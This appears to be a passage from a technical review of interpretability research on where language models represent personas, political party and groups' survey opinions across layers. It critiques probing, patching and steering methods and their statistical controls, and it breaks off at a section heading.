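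Results also depend on how researchers make the recipient prompt. Some add random noise to the key words, and others swap in a similar word. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 for recalling facts, and that the peak almost vanished with swapped words. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never normally enters. Persona studies can avoid this problem by swapping "Democrat" for "Republican", since both make natural prompts.

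According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, and copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary. If an answer depends on both the persona and the topic, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

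### What a good probe score can come from

A probe may score well because it has memorised its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can only get such labels right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. These are the results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

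| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gains 0.1 points of accuracy but loses most of its selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Plotting raw accuracy by layer can therefore point to the wrong layer as the one that best represents a property.

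Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes them. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't look like language, because each word gets only one label even though a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

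A newer design, from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), fits personas better. A probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so the paper shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. This keeps each position's average label but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The survey equivalent is to shuffle the groups' answers within each question. A probe that does just as well on the shuffled answers has learned each question's average answer and nothing about the groups.

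The choice of held-out data determines which shortcuts a probe can use. It can predict each question's average answer if only the groups are new, or rely on each group's general leaning if only the questions are new. The strictest test holds out both groups and questions from training.

Leaving out one group at a time can also reverse the predicted order of the groups. If three groups answer "safe" at rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a group-blind baseline predicts each rate from the mean of the other two, the predictions are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Robbani found a correlation of about −0.99 for this reason, and split the groups into halves to test their ordering.

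The persona's name is in the prompt, and groups with similar names often have similar opinions, as neighbouring income brackets do, so a result may reflect the wording alone. Robbani ran the group names through a small separate text encoder, and the distances between them correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64, depending on the attributes. The network's activations are evidence that it represents opinions only to the extent that they improve on this baseline. Jackson and colleagues trained a comparison classifier on the words and word pairs in generated text.

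Networks with random weights give another baseline, which can be hard to beat. "Dead Salmons" reports that probes on every layer of BERT, an early transformer, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words alone had given the probes a lot of information about sentiment.

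Even a probe that passes all of these checks shows only that a property can be decoded. Belinkov's main objection is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers removed a property by repeatedly fitting probes and deleting the directions the probes found. Properties that probes had decoded very well did not always matter for the model's predictions. In another experiment, probes could decode a property from models whose training task did not require them to represent it.

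### Why the best of a thousand locations looks good

If a researcher tests 1,000 locations that contain nothing relevant, each at the 1% level, 10 will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. A map of the whole network will therefore nearly always show some locations that pass by chance, and it is easy to think up a reason why one of them should matter. "Dead Salmons" takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond.

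A permutation test measures how good the luckiest location would look. The researcher shuffles the survey data among the groups, repeats the entire search and records only the best score. After B shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real best) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. Robbani ran 2,000 shuffles. In 5% of them, the best of 1,024 heads correlated with the shuffled survey at or above a cutoff that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. A correlation of 0.4 would seem convincing in a paper that reported only one head. The Bonferroni correction is a simpler method that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 1,024 is about 0.00005), but it is stricter than necessary when many heads carry much the same signal.

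Even when the result for the top-scoring location is significant, luck has inflated its score. A researcher can estimate the true score by choosing the location on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Robbani did this in two ways, choosing a head on three prompt wordings and scoring it on the fourth, and choosing a head on half the groups and scoring it on the other half. The second test is harder because the first reuses the same groups and survey answers. Jackson and colleagues chose their layer on 216 texts and tested it once on the remaining 54. Fixing a location in advance also works if nobody chose it using the same data. Robbani concedes that one head tested as a fixed location was first noticed in lists of top scorers.

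### When an edit misleads

Nearly any large edit to a network changes its output, so steering and patching effects need to be compared with the effects of edits that should have no meaning. For steering, the comparison is a random direction of the same length as v. For patching, Robbani used donors from other groups and a donor vector with its 128 numbers shuffled, which preserves its length but destroys its structure. Patching a prompt with its own activations tests the code, because the output must stay the same if the code is correct.

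The control should also be as large as the edit. Robbani first compared a patch of all 32 heads in a layer with a patch of one random head, so part of any difference could come from the size of the edit. A later sweep corrected this by using a patch of all 32 heads in a random layer as the control.

Edits can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof, simplified here. Suppose all natural activations lie at most 1 from the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference edits, sparse autoencoders and patches of learned subspaces also produced activations outside the normal range in practice.

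A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, particularly when that pathway produces the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested methods for detecting such cases by adding artificial pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts. It also notes a dispute over how common the problem is in real models.

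Some methods keep edited activations closer to those the model normally produces. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a test that rescales v to the size of the difference between two matched prompts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface where natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line.

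The software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the natural mean, where the units account for how much natural activations vary in each direction. For normally distributed activations with 128 numbers, the typical distance from the mean is about 11, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything without rescaling. A threshold set using fresh natural activations would be safer.

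Backup pathways cause the opposite error, making a part of the network look unused when it isn't. If layers 12 and 18 both pass on the respondent's party, and either is enough, the answer changes only when both are removed. Editing several layers together helps, as does patching early at the persona's own token so that everything later receives the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that patching a component restores the behaviour, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that both results hold on new prompts.

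The number of independent trials is often smaller than the total number of trials. Robbani patched 12 pairs of groups on 20 questions each, for a total of 240 trials per combination of attributes, but trials within a pair share the same two personas. If the m trials within each pair have a correlation of r with one another, n total trials are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If r were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 240 trials would be equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

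Robbani therefore averaged within each pair and tested the 12 averages. If the patch does nothing, each average is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test compares the real result with all 2¹² = 4,096 ways of assigning the signs. The pairs still overlap somewhat, because the 12 pairs have 24 places and there are only 18 groups, each a combination of age and party. Attention heads have a similar problem because heads in the same layer share their inputs, so *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffles head labels only within a layer.

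### Evidence that information is present, formed or used

Suppose someone reports that a model represents the party gap on community safety at layer 14. Showing that the information is present there requires a probe that can predict the 12-point gap for questions and groups it was not fitted on. Its predictions must be more accurate than those made from the group-blind baseline, from the similarity of the group names, or by a probe on a network with random weights.

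To claim that the information formed at layer 14, the researcher also has to show that it wasn't available before that layer. A drop in the probe's error at the last token isn't enough, because attention may have copied in something the network had already computed at an earlier token. So the researcher has to probe the earlier tokens too, and should use a more flexible probe to check for information in a less readable form. If the information did form at layer 14, removing what that layer adds to the stream should make the gap harder to read in later layers.

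However accurate a probe is, it takes an intervention to show that the model uses the information the probe finds. If the model does use it, a patch of natural size at layer 14 should move the answer for Democrats towards the Republicans' answer, and by more than control patches of the same size do. The same should hold for pairs of groups that were not used to choose the layer. The size of the effect also matters. In the example, changing the persona moves the model's answer by only 2 points, so the network could contain the full 12-point gap and still use very little of it.

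## At what depth the author's type can be read

In most tested models, a linear probe can read the author's type before the network's halfway point and can still read it at the last layer. Individual papers report a much wider range of depths, from the first quarter of the network to its final layer, largely because they measure different things. Nearly all of them test for the type itself, such as a party, a nationality or a trait. The answer that type would give to a particular question may become readable at other layers.

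### When the prompt names the type

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, told 11 open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions as someone neurotic, extraverted or agreeable. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the prompted trait from the final token's activation. They measured V-information, which is how much the activation reduces the probe's uncertainty about the trait compared with a blank input. The three traits are equally common, so the uncertainty starts at ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the maximum possible V-information.

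In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the measure averaged 0.42 over the first four layers, 0.88 over the next four and 1.04 over the four after that. From layer 12 onward it was at the ceiling. Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers, but a probe nearly perfect by layer 12 can't be used to rank the layers above it by how strongly they encode personality. Much of the early rise may also come from the model copying the trait's name from the prompt.

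Kim and colleagues set a harder task by naming a person but not the party, so the model has to recall something about that person to place them on the political scale. Each prompt asked for a statement by one of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and started the reply with the politician's name. The researchers probed the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in each of three post-trained models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. The probes predicted each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists estimate from votes to measure ideology from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

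Many heads in layers 10 to 20 predicted the scores of politicians left out of the fitting with a rank correlation of around 0.8. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama (layer 15 of 32), 0.846 in Mistral (layer 16) and 0.861 in Vicuna (layer 24). More flexible probes did about as well. When the researchers shuffled the scores among politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, which is roughly the highest value expected by chance from 1,024 uninformative heads with this many politicians.

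Party alone could produce these correlations, so they don't establish that the heads represent a fine-grained scale from left to right. If two parties of equal size don't overlap on the scale, a predictor that gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another has a rank correlation of √3/2, or 0.87, with the true order. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads in each model gave 0.864 to 0.885, which is hardly better. Calculating the correlation within each party would show whether the heads represent more than party. A second test, in which the prompt named a news outlet instead of a politician, gives better evidence for a general left-right direction. Without refitting, the same probes ranked 400 outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

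### When the model has to infer the type from text

Most web text doesn't state its author's party, so inferring the party from the text itself is closer to what a model does in pre-training. Tam (2026) tested this in *The Amplifying Mirror* with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B received the text of one tweet at a time, and a linear classifier at each layer predicted the author's party from the activation at the last token.

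Tam reports the results as AUC, the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, climbed to 0.89 by layer 13 and passed 0.92 at layer 14 of 32. It then rose slowly to its highest value, 0.945, at the last layer. Layer 18, the focus of the paper, had a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. Tam chose it for steering because the direction was stable by that layer and a change there could still affect later layers.

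Attention first has to bring information from the tweet's words to the last token, so the low scores in the first layers don't mean that the words reveal little about party. This probably explains part of the rise up to layer 14. The probe may also recognise individual politicians. The data contain many tweets by each politician, and if some of them were in the training data, the probe could use that politician's habits to classify the rest. Testing only on politicians whose tweets were all left out of training would prevent this.

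The model's answers were much less accurate than the probe's. When Tam asked the model directly for the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. At layer 18, the probe's average scores for Republicans and Democrats were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of cases correctly. Tam attributes part of the gap to tweets with no political content, but those would lower the probe's accuracy too.

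In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) place personas much later in the network. They used short statements that a language model had written for 14 personas, including conservatives, liberals, utilitarians and extraverts. Each persona had 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that did not. They ran the statements through three post-trained models with 32 layers and took the activations at the last token. They then reduced these activations to their principal components, the directions along which they varied most, and measured how far apart the two sets were. The distance was largest in layers 20 to 31 (counting from 0), and in Llama 3 8B the last layer generally separated the sets most clearly.

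However, the distance between groups is a poor guide to the depth at which they can be told apart. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors usually get longer, and the distances between them grow even if the groups are no easier to distinguish. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the centres of the two sets of statements rose from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31. The silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to those between them and so isn't affected by overall scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, out of a maximum of 1. The two sets were therefore already fairly distinct at layer 1.

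Separating statements that fit a persona from those that don't is easier than telling personas apart. Cintas and colleagues searched the last layer of Llama 3 for the subset of activations that best marked each persona. Their method detected liberal statements among non-liberal ones with a precision of 0.89, but among statements by other political personas with a precision of only 0.57.

### When the model writes as the type

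Jackson and colleagues had the post-trained Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to academic articles, half with a British persona and half with a Chinese one. They then trained a probe at each of 35 layers to predict the persona's nationality from a text's average activation. The probe at layer 18, about halfway through the model, did best, with a cross-validation accuracy of 0.968, and it classified all 54 held-out texts correctly. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.499. Among six layers examined more closely, the gap between British and Chinese scores was largest at layer 10 and next largest at layer 18, so the signal didn't build steadily towards the output.

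For comparison, a classifier that used only the words of the texts scored 0.371, which is worse than guessing, probably because of the study's design. Each writing task has six texts, three British and three Chinese, so leaving out one British text leaves three Chinese texts and two British ones on the same task. This pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, so its score is a poor measure of how much the words reveal.

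The probe may not depend on the written text either. While the model writes, it can still attend to the prompt, so the activations at each new token can include the nationality copied from it. Jackson and colleagues analysed the grammar and tone of whole sentences and found no significant difference between the British and Chinese texts, which fits this explanation. Running the finished texts through the model without the prompt would test it.

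### Where an edit changes the output

Probes can do well at layers where edits have little effect. Kim and colleagues added their probes' directions to the outputs of predictive heads in Llama-2-7b-chat while it wrote about political issues, and had another language model rate the slant of the text. When they edited layers 1 to 21, the correlation between the strength of the edit and the slant was 0.54. For layers 22 to 32 it was −0.02, although heads there also predicted ideology. The earlier group has nearly twice as many layers, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

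Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 18 on 150 political prompts, with changes of 15 to 30% of the activation's length. When pushed in the Republican direction, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of a nightmare for taxpayers, and when pushed in the Democratic direction, it praised comprehensive coverage for everyone. The edits also changed the style of the text and made the model invent quotations from real politicians. But they didn't control opinion reliably. Among the five prompts that Tam prints as examples, one push in the Republican direction made the model argue against repealing Obamacare, and another made it argue that enlarging the Supreme Court would be constitutional.

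Other edits work late in the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates a post-trained model's default Assistant persona from 275 other roles, such as bard, consultant and ghost. Their edit, activation capping, returns an activation to a fixed limit only when it moves too far from the Assistant along this direction. They tried it on different ranges of layers to find which reduced harmful replies most without damaging the model's other abilities. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, where capping cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%.

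This result is compatible with the failure of late edits in Llama-2-7b-chat. Capping changes the residual stream directly, while editing a few late heads changes only what those heads add to it. The stream may already contain a strong signal in the opposite direction.

### Why the reported depths differ

The table lists the depths in the order they occur in the network. All the models in it are post-trained, except the base models that Ju and colleagues also tested.

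| Study | Models | Source of the author type | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | 11 models, 6–8B | Trait named in the prompt | Information available to a linear probe | Rises in layers 5–12 of about 32, then flat |
| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B | Party inferred from a tweet | AUC of a linear probe | Above 0.92 from layer 14 of 32 (44%), highest at the last |
| Kim and colleagues | Three 7B models | Politician named in the prompt | Rank correlation for single heads | Best at layers 15, 16 and 24 of 32 (47%, 50%, 75%) |
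| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Direction added to heads | Change in political slant | Layers 1–21 of 32 (up to 66%) |
| Jackson and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Nationality named in the prompt, read from generated text | Accuracy of a linear probe | Best at layer 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Cintas and colleagues | Three 7–8B models | Statement that fits a persona | Distance between groups | Final third of 32 layers |
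| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Role-playing prompt | Fewer harmful replies after capping | 72–83% and 70–89% |

Ju et al. and Tam both probed the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, so their curves don't differ because of the model. A trait named in the prompt could be read almost perfectly by layers 8 to 11, while accuracy in reading the party behind a tweet levelled off at around layer 14. This order makes sense, because a named trait only has to reach the final token, whereas the model has to infer a party from several words. The studies used different measures, so the gap of a few layers is approximate.

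The results also depend on which part of the network a researcher probes. A probe on the residual stream can stay accurate once the stream contains the author's type, but a head's output contains only what that head copies at that layer. If middle-layer heads copy the author's type to the last token, later heads need not copy it again, and probes on them can do worse even though the type is still in the stream. This could explain why ideology was most readable in middle-layer heads, while probes on the stream stayed accurate through the last layer.

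Once a probe's score levels off across layers, the layer where it peaks means little. Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat come from the same base model, yet Vicuna's best head is nine layers later than Llama-2-7b-chat's, and its correlation is only 0.007 higher. The depth at which a probe first comes close to its best score is more informative. By this measure, a trait named in the prompt becomes readable between a quarter and a third of the way through the model, and a party inferred from text becomes readable just before the halfway point.

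An edit to the author's type has to come late enough that the model already represents the type, but early enough that later layers can use it to choose words. Middle layers therefore tend to be better for editing, even when a probe is most accurate at the last layer.

### What base models already contain

Ju and colleagues tested four pairs of base and post-trained models. These are the average values of V-information for three of them, with a ceiling of about 1.10:

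| Model | Layers 0–3 | Layers 4–7 | Layers 8–11 | Layers 12–15 | Layers 24–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
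| Qwen 2.5 7B, post-trained | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The base models were slightly ahead in layers 4 to 7 in all four pairs. In later layers, most post-trained models led by 1 to 3%. Ju and colleagues attribute this to better encoding of personality, but such a small lead is weak evidence when scores are near the maximum. The post-trained model was well ahead only in the middle layers of Qwen. Post-training isn't needed to make a named trait readable.

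The evidence on political party is less direct. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 unfinished sentences, some political ("Abortion access in America should be") and some not ("The best way to cook a steak is"). Tam scored the activations at layer 18 along the party direction learned from the tweets. The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25, and the post-trained model's from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model continued many political sentences in a partisan voice, while the post-trained model gave balanced summaries.

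Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the output. The claim that the structure stayed intact rests on a direction learned from the post-trained model. Tam trained no probe on the base model and acknowledges that the direction's scores may not measure partisanship. They seem to measure it to some extent, since a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, scored highest and one about the American Civil Liberties Union scored lowest.

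The prompt format could also explain why the post-trained model's scores span a narrower range. The post-trained model starts a new reply, as in a chat, whereas the base model continues the sentence. If the post-trained model received the prompts in its usual chat format, they all ended with the same tokens, which would make the activations at the last token more alike regardless of any effect of post-training.

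The party direction also measures style. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find which features contributed to the post-trained model's scores. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the feature that contributed most responds to numbered points and cited statistics on any topic. Of the tweets that activated it most, 18 were by Republicans and 2 by Democrats. A model that writes in numbered points can therefore score as slightly Republican without expressing a Republican opinion.

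Tam supports the claim that post-training cut the connection to the output with evidence from steering. Adding a feature linked to attacks on President Biden or to progressive advocacy gave the base model's text a partisan tone, while the post-trained model's text stayed balanced. This is hard to reconcile with Tam's other experiment, in which steering along the whole party direction changed the post-trained model's opinions. A single feature covers less than the whole direction, and the prompt formats seem to differ. Post-training may have made the partisan structure harder to trigger without disconnecting it.

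Lu and colleagues tested a base model on a wider range of personas. They took texts that the post-trained Gemma 2 27B wrote in various roles, ran them through the base version, and extracted the main directions along which the roles differed. These were nearly identical to the directions in the post-trained model. A base model can therefore distinguish the roles in text it processes, though it may not use the same directions when it generates text.

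The researchers steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the Assistant direction from their post-trained versions and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models describe supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model already represented.

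Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for some character traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pre-training. The directions may form even earlier, because the method can only find them once the model writes coherent text in which the trait is visible. The malice direction reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction barely worked even at the end of training. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions rarely exceed 0.05, but low enough that the directions may have changed considerably later in training. The researchers extracted every direction at layer 16 or 20, so the study can't show whether personas move to other depths during training.

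The direction also depends on how researchers elicit the persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited malice from the finished base model with character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the three resulting directions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another. Each direction still made the model's text more malicious in the other formats, and the effect was statistically significant in all but one combination. A persona in a base model thus seems to have several usable directions, and a study that extracts only one may miss the others.

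## Reading a group's answers from each layer

A language model can represent that a respondent is a Republican without representing what Republicans think about crime in their community. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Jahanparast and colleagues looked for representations of what groups think. They trained probes to predict the full distribution of a group's answers from the residual stream, and the probes' predictions were much closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were. The figures below, by model, layer and group, come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes.

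### Probes against the model's own answers

Each prompt named one of 22 American groups, such as Protestants, people from the South or people earning under $30,000, and then asked a question from Pew's surveys. The researchers used three models with 32 layers: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The first two names normally refer to base models, and Vicuna is post-trained. For the model's own answer, they took the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. For the probe's answer, they took the residual stream x at a given layer and fitted one vector of weights θ for each option:

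predicted share for option k = exp(θ_k · x) / sum over all options j of exp(θ_j · x)

The stream has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for a two-option question has 8,192 weights. There were 603 questions with two options and 679 with three. The researchers fitted the probes on 70% of the questions, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 20%, without changing the model's own weights.

This is how much lower the probe's KL divergence from the survey was than the model's:

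| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 71% |

The paper's headline range, a 52 to 66% reduction in divergence, is for Llama. At 66%, the probe's divergence was about a third of the model's. An abstract written before the paper's acceptance gave a range of 50 to 59%. The probe's advantage held across three ways of introducing the group. More flexible probes did almost as well as linear ones, with an average difference in KL divergence of 0.005.

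Jahanparast and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the survey data with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the network's weights. The probes achieved at least 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning at 1/278 of the cost. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly improves how the model uses information it already had.

### The rise in the middle layers

The probes improved quickly, mainly between layers 10 and 15 of 32, or 31 to 47% of the way through the network. Their performance then stayed level through the last layer.

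Probes for the author's type level off at a similar depth to probes for the group's answers, or slightly earlier. This doesn't show that the network identifies the group first and then works out its answers, because most of the variation between answers usually comes from the question rather than the group. An answer probe could improve sharply at layers 10 to 15 because the residual stream at the last token now contains what the question is about and how people in general answer it, with information about the group contributing very little.

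### Whether the unembedding causes the gap

Information still in the stream after the last layer passes through only a normalisation step and the unembedding before the model answers. Jahanparast and colleagues therefore identify the unembedding as the source of the gap. To test this, they retrained only the unembedding on survey answers. Llama's divergence fell by 61.8% on two-option questions and 46.4% on three-option questions, nearly as much as with the probe. This was 75 to 78% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

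The test adds less than it seems to. The unembedding has a row of weights u for every token, so the model's relative preference between options A and B is

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) · x)

For a probe on the last layer, it is

P(A) / P(B) = exp((θ_A − θ_B) · x)

These formulas are the same apart from the normalisation. Retraining can replace u_A and u_B with the probe's weights, so if a probe on the last layer does well, a retrained unembedding is almost certain to do well too. Both results show that the final stream encodes the information linearly, but not that the original unembedding causes the gap, because the later layers could equally have closed it by writing the answer along the directions that the unembedding already reads.

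*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests the unembedding without training it on the task. It decodes the final hidden state from one pre-training checkpoint with the unembedding from another, so any change in the answer comes from the unembedding alone. A linear probe on the same hidden state measures how much information was available to read. The tasks include choosing the greater of two numbers, but the method would also work for opinions in any base model with public checkpoints, such as OLMo-3-7B. If an unembedding from another checkpoint recovered a group's answers, training on surveys could not explain the improvement. The paper also reports the best result from a sweep over many checkpoints, which needs a correction because the best of many results may be high partly by chance.

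### Features for each group and what steering them does

To find where the group information enters the residual stream, Jahanparast and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of each layer's attention heads, using 69,042 prompts. The autoencoder keeps the 100 strongest of 2,048 features and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising large features in the loss. They scored each feature by how well its activity picked out prompts that named a given group. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's activations that occur on that group's prompts) and recall (the share of that group's prompts on which the feature is active). In layers 10 to 16, many features scored close to 1.

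These features identify the group, but that doesn't show that they represent its opinions. The researchers trained the autoencoders on activations at the group's own token, so a feature that is active only for Protestants could be little more than a detector for the word.

The steering experiment tests whether the answers depend on these features. It pairs a base group, such as atheists, with a source group defined by the same kind of attribute, such as Protestants. A group's top features are those that have an F1 above 0.7 and are more than ten times as active for that group as for the others defined by that attribute. The researchers ran the atheist prompt, set the atheists' top features to zero, and set the Protestants' top features to their values from the Protestant prompt, multiplied by a factor δ. They then decoded the result and continued the forward pass. They used a fifth of the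 data to choose δ from 5, 10, 15 and 25, and reported results on the rest.

The score for each pair of groups is

score = 1 − KL(source answer, steered answer) / KL(source answer, base answer)

In the formula as printed in the summary, the source, target and steered answers all come from the model. The source and target answers are those it gives when the prompt names each group, not the groups' survey answers. A score of 1 means that steering had the same effect as changing the group's name in the prompt, and 0 means that steering brought the answer no closer to the target.

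A steered answer can therefore score high and still match the survey poorly. In the invented example about community safety, the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.75 for Democrats and 0.73 for Republicans, while the survey figure for Republicans was 0.68. Steering the Democrats' answer to 0.735 would score 0.94, even though it would move the answer by only 1.5 percentage points and leave it 5.5 points from the survey figure.

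The scores also look larger than the movements behind them. For small differences, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the distance, so an answer that moves halfway to its target already scores about 0.75. The last column below converts the scores on this basis, assuming that the answer moves straight towards its target:

| Direction of steering | Score | Approximate share of the way |
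|---|---|---|
| Less than high school → college graduate | 0.942 | 76% |
| Under $30,000 → $100,000 or more | 0.893 | 67% |
| Protestant → atheist | 0.633 | 39% |
| Atheist → Protestant | 0.372 | 21% |
| Average of 17 directions | 0.440 | 25% |

Education and income were the easiest to steer. Jahanparast and colleagues link the difference between the two religious directions to how many highly selective features each group has. They left out some ideological groups because too few features met the thresholds, so the experiment provides little evidence about the political differences that most other studies measure. Steering layers 9 to 18 achieved 95% of the effect of steering every layer, which fits the depth at which the probes improve.

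The smallest multiplier was 5, while a multiplier of 1 would copy the features at their natural strength, so the edits may have pushed activations well outside their normal range. Even if they didn't, the experiment shows only that the model's answers depend on features that name the group. It doesn't show that they depend on the more accurate answers the probes recover, which are the hidden knowledge the model is claimed to have.

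### What a probe learns from survey answers

The comparison between a probe and the model's answer favors the probe, because the researchers fitted the probe to thousands of survey results and gave the model none. Some of the probe's advantage must come from learning what survey answers look like.

Calibration alone can greatly reduce the divergence from survey answers. Suppose 70% of a group agree with a statement and the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.98. The KL divergence of the model's prediction from the survey is 0.83 bits. A rule that always predicts 50%, regardless of the model, group or question, has a divergence of 0.12 bits. That is 86% lower, a larger reduction than any in the table of probe results. Vicuna, the only model that is certainly post-trained, had the largest gains, as one would expect if overconfident answers explain much of the gap.

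Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a different problem in base models: many of their answers depend on the order and labels of the options. A probe fitted to real answers doesn't have the model's bias toward a particular letter, which is another reason it improves on the model's answers.

A fairer comparison would give the model's answers the same help. A researcher could fit a simple correction on the training questions:

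corrected probability of option k ∝ exp(b_k) × (model's probability of option k)^(1/T)

Here b_k removes a preference for a letter, and T makes the answers more or less confident. For two options, the correction has two adjustable numbers, while the probe has 8,192. If the probe still did much better than the corrected answers on new questions, that would be good evidence that the stream contains information about opinions that the answers lack. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes a related approach by eliciting answer distributions from models and calibrating them to human ones, with success that varies by group.

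However, calibration can't explain the shape of the curve across layers. Probes at layers 3 and 15 learn from the same survey answers and can pick up the typical answer and the right level of confidence equally easily, so any advantage at layer 15 must come from the activations. The drop in divergence across layers 10 to 15 is therefore better evidence of real information than the headline comparison with the model's answers. But the drop still combines the average with the group difference, and in Robbani's test, a group-blind baseline did better than the probes.

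It also matters how the model's own answer is measured, since letter probabilities are only one way to get it. According to *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, models can state a group's answer distribution better than they can reproduce it by sampling, and letter probabilities can substantially underestimate what they can report. Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same advantage for stated percentages in larger post-trained models. Some of the information missing from the letter probabilities can therefore be obtained without a probe, by asking the model for the group's percentages.

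### The same dispute over facts

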